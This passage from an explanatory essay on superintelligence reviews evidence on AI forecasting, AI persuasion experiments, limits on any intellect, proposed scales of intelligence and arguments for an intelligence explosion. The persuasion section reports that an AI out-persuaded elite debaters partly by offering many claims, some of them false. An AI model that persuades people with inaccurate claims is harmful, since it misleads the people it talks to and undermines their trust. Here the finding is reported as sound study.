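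Neither result comes from quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor described. The Cup covers many kinds of events, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares success in such tournaments to exhibition results because they are not strict head-to-head contests. According to *The copier line*, the human scores on ForecastBench came from a single round in July 2024, so the machines were compared with scores that were two years old.

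Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that superforecasting is a team process that combines the judgements of many trained people. Good Judgment sells such forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams too. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market could score well with little insight of its own.

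AI forecasters are also less proven on the questions that matter most for decisions, such as how a change in policy would affect crime. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says that AI now equals or beats top people on ordinary questions. But AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

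The prediction therefore still holds in its strict form, though by a smaller margin than in 2025. AI now forecasts about as well as very good human forecasters, but nobody has shown that it clearly beats a well-run team on geopolitics. If its forecasting is going to level off at about the human level, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, that should become clear in the next year or two.

Alexander has tried to estimate how much better forecasting could get. On his rough scale, professional superforecasters score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on its predecessor. Three analogies of this kind, including one with chess, put the ceiling at 56, 65 and 85. The practical gains are smaller than those scores suggest. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something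 that then happened, the three hypothetical AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%.

Alexander makes clear that these figures are little better than educated guesses, and he gives only about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. One reason for doubt is a 2010 study co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets did only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenue. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep their matches unpredictable, whereas many political questions are easier to forecast. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that he still trusts extrapolation too much. It also argues that a ceiling on forecasting, if there is one, would do little to vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view of AI.

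### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, and it counts more heavily against a ceiling at human ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The table compares their change in agreement with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

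| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers assessed 275 people individually in the first two experiments, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

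However, the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won by giving people more reasons, some of them false, in the time available. In Bostrom's terms, it was a fast persuader of roughly expert quality. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier view that speed mattered in few areas.

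In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. However, the canvassers were typing, and they presumably do most of their work another way.

Narayanan and Kapoor had answered this kind of evidence in advance. In their essay, they dismiss an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because the cost was small and people often donate willingly. That objection is stronger when only £1 is at stake, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice at all. So their explicit prediction, about people acting against their own interest, remains untested. A real test would need an AI to talk people into something that clearly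 harmed them, and researchers can't ethically run one at any serious scale.

The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. They named persuasion as an area where trained people are already near the limit, but in these experiments AI moved opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did. A defender could reply that the extra persuasion didn't last. When researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Perhaps the limit is on how much one conversation can permanently change a person. An AI that talked to the same people every week might get around that limit, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this.

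### What no intellect could do

Some limits apply to every mind, and the strictest is logical. In 1936 Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether it has a proof. AI can find more proofs than people do, but it is subject to the same limit.

Intractability is a looser limit that matters more often. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it exactly grows so fast with its size that large cases become impractical. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. For example, nobody has found an efficient exact method for planning the shortest delivery route through many towns. Delivery companies don't need one, since a route 1% longer than the shortest is good enough. A superintelligence could look for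 better approximate methods, so intractability would limit its usefulness much less than its ability to find perfect solutions.

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) draw a much stronger conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can collect any number of examples of human behaviour and has to find a program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance. They prove that no efficient learning method can reliably find such a program, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard. If the proof applies to real AI, machine learning will not produce human-like minds in any reasonable time.

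In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the behaviour to be learned. Learning an arbitrary pattern may be hopeless, but human behaviour is a particular pattern and may have plenty of structure that a learning method can exploit. This objection seems decisive, because it would take a further proof to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. A superintelligence also wouldn't need to resemble a person, just as a chess engine doesn't need to play like one.

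Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a different way. Small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every *d* days, from *e* at the start to the largest tolerable error *E*, a forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If the error in a forecast doubles daily, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring a million times more accurately extends it by about 20. Better reasoning about the same measurements can't recover detail that they never contained. But a clever mind can still predict averages, as climate scientists do, or intervene to control the outcome. For example, a person who can't predict a coin toss can still place the coin heads up.

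Finally, some knowledge comes only from experiment. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, thought alone can't show which is true, although a better mind might think of a third theory or a measurement that would distinguish the two. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A researcher who tests the explanations one by one may need 999 experiments, but one who could design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations would need at most ten. No intellect could guarantee an answer in fewer, and if each experiment were a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia, even ten could take decades.

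## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

One person can be better than another at mathematics and worse at persuasion, and nobody has to decide which of them is more intelligent. But calling a machine superintelligent ranks it far above people in general, which seems to require a scale that covers both. Several researchers have proposed such a scale, while others think none exists, and some conclude that superintelligence is a confused idea.

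### Ladders with superintelligence at the top

The best-known proposal comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and by generality (whether they do one kind of task or a wide range). Above the first level, it compares them with adults who have the relevant skill.

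| Level | Performance | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
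| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things. A general system at level 5 would be a superintelligence that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. It might also do things that no person can, such as communicate with animals.

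Nobody could use the ladder to certify a superintelligence yet, because Morris and colleagues neither choose the tasks nor say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also weak at some tasks. Their choice of comparison group is also inconsistent. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert because it drew better than most people can, although their own rule would compare it with skilled illustrators.

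Later work has found other gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five degrees of generality because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to a simple split between narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ladder has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or tests, which leaves revisions to someone's discretion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the ladder, says existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

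The top level also requires no minimum margin over human performance, so a system only slightly better than the best person at each task would reach it without meeting Bostrom's definition.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, sets a harder test. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5. A level 5 system must beat teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tasks. The margin in each family is

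(AI's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference,

and Chojecki suggests a minimum of 2, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

However, a statistically significant lead can be small. Suppose an AI leads by one percentage point on average, and its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is two points and the margin is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to half a point and the margin rises to 2, so the same AI passes.

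Five other requirements apply at level 5. The system must:

- coordinate teams of agents well and give accurate probabilities (and, if it has a body, act reliably and safely)
- do its work cheaply
- keep finding useful new tools and improvements by itself
- score far above the previous level on an overall index
- show returns to self-improvement that are not shrinking in at least 80% of task families, and shrink only slightly in the rest

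These requirements make self-improvement part of the definition. A machine that far outdid every expert team but had stopped improving would not qualify, although most people would call it a superintelligence. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system ("baby AGI") will reach level 5 in finite time under certain conditions. One condition is that its margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it is large enough, which assumes most of the conclusion.

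Chojecki's index combines ten scores between 0 and 1, for abilities such as planning and memory, into a geometric mean, which heavily penalises low scores. The choice of average can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth, while another scores 0.8 on all ten. With equal weights, the first ranks higher on an ordinary average, by 0.82 to 0.80, but the second ranks higher on a geometric mean, by 0.80 to 0.72. A later version of the scale, in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), replaces the single number with a list of scores, one for each family of tasks. This avoids the choice of average, but it doesn't rank two systems when each leads on some scores.

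### Universal intelligence

A formula might avoid such choices if it covered every possible task and weighted each one by a fixed rule. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed such a formula. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind and is one of Morris's co-authors.) They started from some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form, this becomes

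Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess, that responds to each action with new information and perhaps a reward. The sum includes every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
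- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row are simple in this sense, because a very short program can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 20-bit environment counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.
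- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. Anyone who answers 10 is assuming that the simpler rule is more likely.

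Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. The formula therefore distinguishes a narrow superhuman system from a general one.

It is much less useful for measuring a real machine. No program can calculate K exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, so performing perfectly in it would barely change an agent's score. Many jobs people might want a superintelligence to do, such as medical research, are presumably at least that complex.

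### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language. A task that takes one command in one language may take fifty lines in another. Legg and Hutter therefore define K relative to a reference machine, an abstract computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for the new machine. Mathematicians can often ignore such a constant, but K is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

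Suppose only two environments exist, chess and a maze. Agent A gets the full reward at chess and nothing in the maze, and agent B does the reverse. If chess takes 10 bits to describe on one machine and the maze takes 20, A's score is about a thousand times B's. If the maze takes 10 bits on another machine and chess takes 20, B leads by the same factor, even though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for any environment, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment.

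*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent gets the highest possible score if and only if it acts optimally given the weights in the formula. The "most intelligent" agent is therefore the one best adapted to whatever assumptions about the world are built into the measure.

Allowing only natural machines, which have no mazes or chess games built in, would rule out the most absurd rankings. There is still no agreed test of which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter note that the translator is short for reasonable machines, but even a short translator could reverse the order of two closely matched agents. The formula makes "intelligence in general" precise, but it can't provide a neutral ranking.

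### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to count more directly against the idea of general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. If one method does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others.

Suppose, for example, that a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and must guess the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, the third digit is as likely to be zero as one, whatever came before. A program that follows patterns in the digits will be right half the time, and so will one that always guesses against them.

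If the theorems applied to the real world, learning from experience would be useless and no mind could be generally better than another. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. The theorems don't apply to the real world either, because the past is a good guide to many things. Human intelligence is evidence of this, since people use much the same brain for farming, medicine and building aircraft.

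So the theorems rule out a mind that is better than others on average across every logically possible problem, but not one that is better at the problems the world actually contains. Ranking minds on those problems requires deciding how much more some count than others, and Leike and Hutter's result shows that mathematics alone can't settle this.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly also thinks that every mind involves trade-offs, so none can be best at everything. Riemer and Peter argued similarly in 2026 that there is no single scale of intelligence for machines to move up.

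Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but a machine could still be better than people at nearly everything. If one athlete beats another in all ten events of a decathlon, she wins under any sensible scoring system. The choice of scoring system matters only when the results are mixed, and even then it may not matter much. Suppose a machine beats people on 95 tasks out of 100 and loses on the other five, by the same margin on every task. People score higher overall only if those five tasks have more than half the total weight, which means they would have to count, on average, over 19 times as much as the others.

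The point about trade-offs is weaker than it looks, because a machine only has to beat humans, not the best possible specialist in every field. Human brains have a fixed size and a limited energy supply. A modern phone takes worse pictures than the best modern camera, but it outperforms most of the separate cameras, music players and navigation devices that people carried in the 1990s.

However, a machine could not be better than people in every conceivable situation. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the money, and an intelligent player soon says yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the 13th round, so a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, across all computable environments, no agent can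 do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. This result does little to undermine Bostrom's definition, which covers only "domains of interest", because few people are interested in games designed to punish good reasoning.

Mixed results are a bigger problem for the idea of human-level AI, because whether an uneven system has reached human level may depend entirely on how one weights the tasks. That question might never have a clear answer, even if it later became obvious that some machine was superintelligent.

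*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), co-written by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that humans aren't truly general, and that developers should drop the goal of generality and aim for specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. The disagreement is mostly about how to build powerful AI. A system that could learn to do any important job better than a person, and keep its old skills as it learned new ones, would eventually meet Bostrom's definition. So might a large collection of specialists that worked well together.

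### Whether abilities go together

A single score is most useful when abilities rise and fall together, as they largely do in people. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests, when psychologists use them correctly, all measure approximately the same thing. Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which makes a single index such as the ECI informative.

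The correlation doesn't show that a single thing called intelligence causes the results. Height and reading ability are correlated in schoolchildren because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, which would raise their scores on many unrelated tests. Companies also train models with the same well-known kinds of test in mind.

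Legg and Hutter point out another danger in applying human tests to machines. An IQ test works partly because a person who can complete number sequences also has the other abilities of a human mind. A program might have only a set of special methods for solving IQ questions, in which case it could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

The ECI is less vulnerable to this because it draws on many benchmarks, and it is good evidence that AI has improved broadly. No one knows whether the correlation will continue beyond the human range, and some abilities might keep improving long after others have stalled.

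### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that such tests measure skill rather than intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A machine could excel at a thousand tasks because its developers gave it enormous amounts of practice at each one. Chollet would call it skilled, but he would call it intelligent only to the extent that it could master an unfamiliar task with little practice or built-in knowledge.

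Legg and Hutter use chess to illustrate a similar difference. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work on it.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, applies this idea to simple games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player. People can solve all the games. The foundation's 2026 reports, *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, give these results for the leading models:

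| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The foundation uses the standard harness for comparisons because it works the same way for every company's models. The other harness lets Astra use features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view, which probably matter a lot in a game where the player has to remember what it has already tried. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference between them is not due to progress over time.

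The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do with good supporting software, which is like allowing a person to take notes. Whether the higher figure measures the model's own intelligence depends on where one draws the boundary between the model and that software. Chollet's definition of intelligence excludes knowledge that engineers build into a system, but a general-purpose memory tool is not knowledge of how to win these games.

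Even the lower figure is a large change for six months. In March, a critic could fairly say that AI had many skills but almost no ability to learn new ones in this setting, which is no longer true. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

However, the test covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the computing power it uses or the data it was trained on. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games might need few actions in a new one, and Chollet would count that practice against it. Prior practice is difficult to measure fairly, since human players also bring years of experience with objects, space and other games.

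Chollet's approach doesn't produce a single ranking by itself either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that efficiency could mean ability per unit of training data, computing power or built-in knowledge. A child may learn from far fewer examples than an AI model but take much longer. Even people who accepted Chollet's definition would still have to agree on how to weight the different inputs and skills.

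### The problem of units

Even if researchers agreed on which of any two systems was more intelligent, they still couldn't say how much more intelligent it was. Ord illustrates this with Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so each gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, as the table shows (leaving out draws). Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate. Some people conclude that their progress is merely linear, although their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially.

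| Lead over a fixed opponent | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 points | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 points | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a program gains 400 points every few years, its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning, but its chance of winning eventually barely rises as it nears 100%. All three measures describe the same games, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

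Reliability raises the same problem. A system that improves from 99% to 99.99% correct gains less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 100 to 10,000. If it stopped making mistakes, that number would become infinite, while its accuracy would reach only 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

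IQ can't supply the units for a single scale of intelligence, because an IQ score is a position within a population. If the standard deviation is 15, the top person out of eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 1,000 would imply a population too large ever to exist, and we couldn't infer from it what a machine with that score could do.

The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress is speeding up, unless there is an independent reason to care about the units. A steady rise in the ECI, for example, could reflect slowing, steady or accelerating gains in what AI can accomplish. A measure tied to a particular result is easier to interpret. One can check whether a machine designs a working chip in a tenth of the time a team of engineers needs, whereas "ten times as intelligent as a person" has no agreed meaning.

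## The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion. His argument is only a few lines long, and most later writing on the subject either revises it or argues against it.

### Good's argument

Set out step by step, the reasoning is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
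2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of each successor, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The fourth step is only implicit in Good's paper. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010).

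That step is questionable because Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, while designing a modern AI model takes thousands of people, a great deal of software and a worldwide chip industry. A machine that outperformed each of those people might still need many copies of itself to match all of them working together.

The fifth step has a more serious problem. Good's premises imply that improvement continues, but they don't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. In one of Chalmers's examples, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says it can, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. If each gain stayed at 10%, the 49th machine would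 be over a hundred times as intelligent as they were.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each with the qualification "absent defeaters":

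1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

The conclusion is that superintelligence will arrive before too long, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban, or a lack of interest in building a successor. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

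"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most talk of an explosion suggests, though Chalmers thought years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps. Prinz (2013) points out that the qualification about defeaters matters a great deal, since the chance of superintelligence depends on the chance of a defeater.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to copy in software. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build AI, because some methods are hard to extend. Parents produce human-level intelligence all the time, but they can't produce geniuses by getting better at reproduction. Similarly, a perfect emulation of a brain is only as intelligent as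 the original. Learning algorithms are easier to extend, because developers can usually improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its creator can always design one that is 10% more intelligent again, the gains compound. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

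A version of the argument also works if there is no such thing as general intelligence. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there could still be an explosion in some of them. This requires one skill that amplifies itself, such as programming, since a machine that is good at programming can build one that is better. Improving that skill must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. This second requirement might not be fully met, because a machine could become an excellent programmer and stay mediocre at medicine or diplomacy.

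Chalmers considers three ways proportionality could fail. Human intelligence might already be near the maximum, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He thinks the first two are unlikely, partly because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the maximum. He takes shrinking gains more seriously, but replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he helped to create the computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

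Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes this example on two grounds. It comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. It also depends on equating intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. The proportionality thesis may be true, but Chalmers gives hardly any evidence for it.

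### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book puts the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once a system does much of its own development, the optimisation power applied to it rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays low for long enough, this leads to an intelligence explosion.

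The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on what happens to recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while optimisation power keeps pace with intelligence, growth is exponential but might still be slow. Bostrom also describes a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months. He supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. He supposes that steady human effort, helped by better software, doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Going from 1 unit of capacity to 2 then takes as much work as going from 2 to 4, so the work per unit halves with each doubling.

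Thorstad replies that the effort was not steady, because each doubling of hardware capacity took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that intelligence kept pace with hardware. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and hardly anyone thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The rising effort weakens Bostrom's case less than it might seem to. At one doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times the effort of one in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of roughly 160,000. Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit of capacity rather than per doubling, so recalcitrance did fall, though a little less steeply than he assumed.

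The gap between hardware and intelligence is a much bigger problem. Chess ratings rose steadily while computing power grew exponentially, so by that measure each further unit of intelligence took more computing power than the last. Chalmers similarly admits that his own argument succeeds on some measures of intelligence and fails on others, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

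In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, treated the question as one about investment. Mental work can go into building faster computers or finding better algorithms, which then supply more mental work to invest in the next round. He called the yield on this process the return on cognitive reinvestment. Part of his evidence was that our ancestors' brains grew several-fold within a few million years, and their abilities grew enormously, with no sign that each step required exponentially more selection pressure.

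The evolution of human brains is some evidence against steeply shrinking gains, but human abilities also grew because people passed on what they had learned. And natural selection didn't become a better designer as brains improved, so the example doesn't show how a loop behaves when the product helps with the design.

### Better software, better chips and more chips

Good wrote about designing machines in general. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and algorithms. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

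They expect AI to take over the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe and collect data from their own researchers. Much knowledge about chips passes from expert to apprentice inside other companies, and testing a new manufacturing process requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

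| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with any earlier loops also running |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and replace the stock of chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

The software feedback loop is the fastest, but it is also the least likely to accelerate. The case for acceleration is simple in chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that. But each round may take years, so an explosion that depended on new factories would give governments far more time to react than one entirely in software.

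None of the delays is fixed. Adjusting a model after its main training takes much less than three months, and AI might find ways to build factories faster. The percentages are also uncertain, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They come from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a companion piece that the same three researchers call a rough research note.

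An explosion could also happen without sustained acceleration. Replacing human researchers with many more AI ones might cause a single large jump in the pace of progress, after which the pace would hold steady or fall. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson's central estimate in 2025 was that about three years of AI progress would happen in one year, with as many as ten possible. That would be enormously disruptive, but far smaller than Bostrom's thousandfold increase.

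How far the process could go depends on the distance to physical limits. Davidson and colleagues measure this distance in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. They estimate that better software could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10^13 before reaching limits, better chip technology by a further factor of a million, and more chips by a further factor of 100,000 or so. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, better software alone would provide about four such improvements. Nobody knows whether that rate would hold, or whether four such improvements beyond human-level AI would amount to superintelligence.

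### Chollet on bodies, culture and science

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* rejects the whole idea. According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that the brain is one part of a system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He argues that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence, so a better brain would achieve little by itself. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human abilities.

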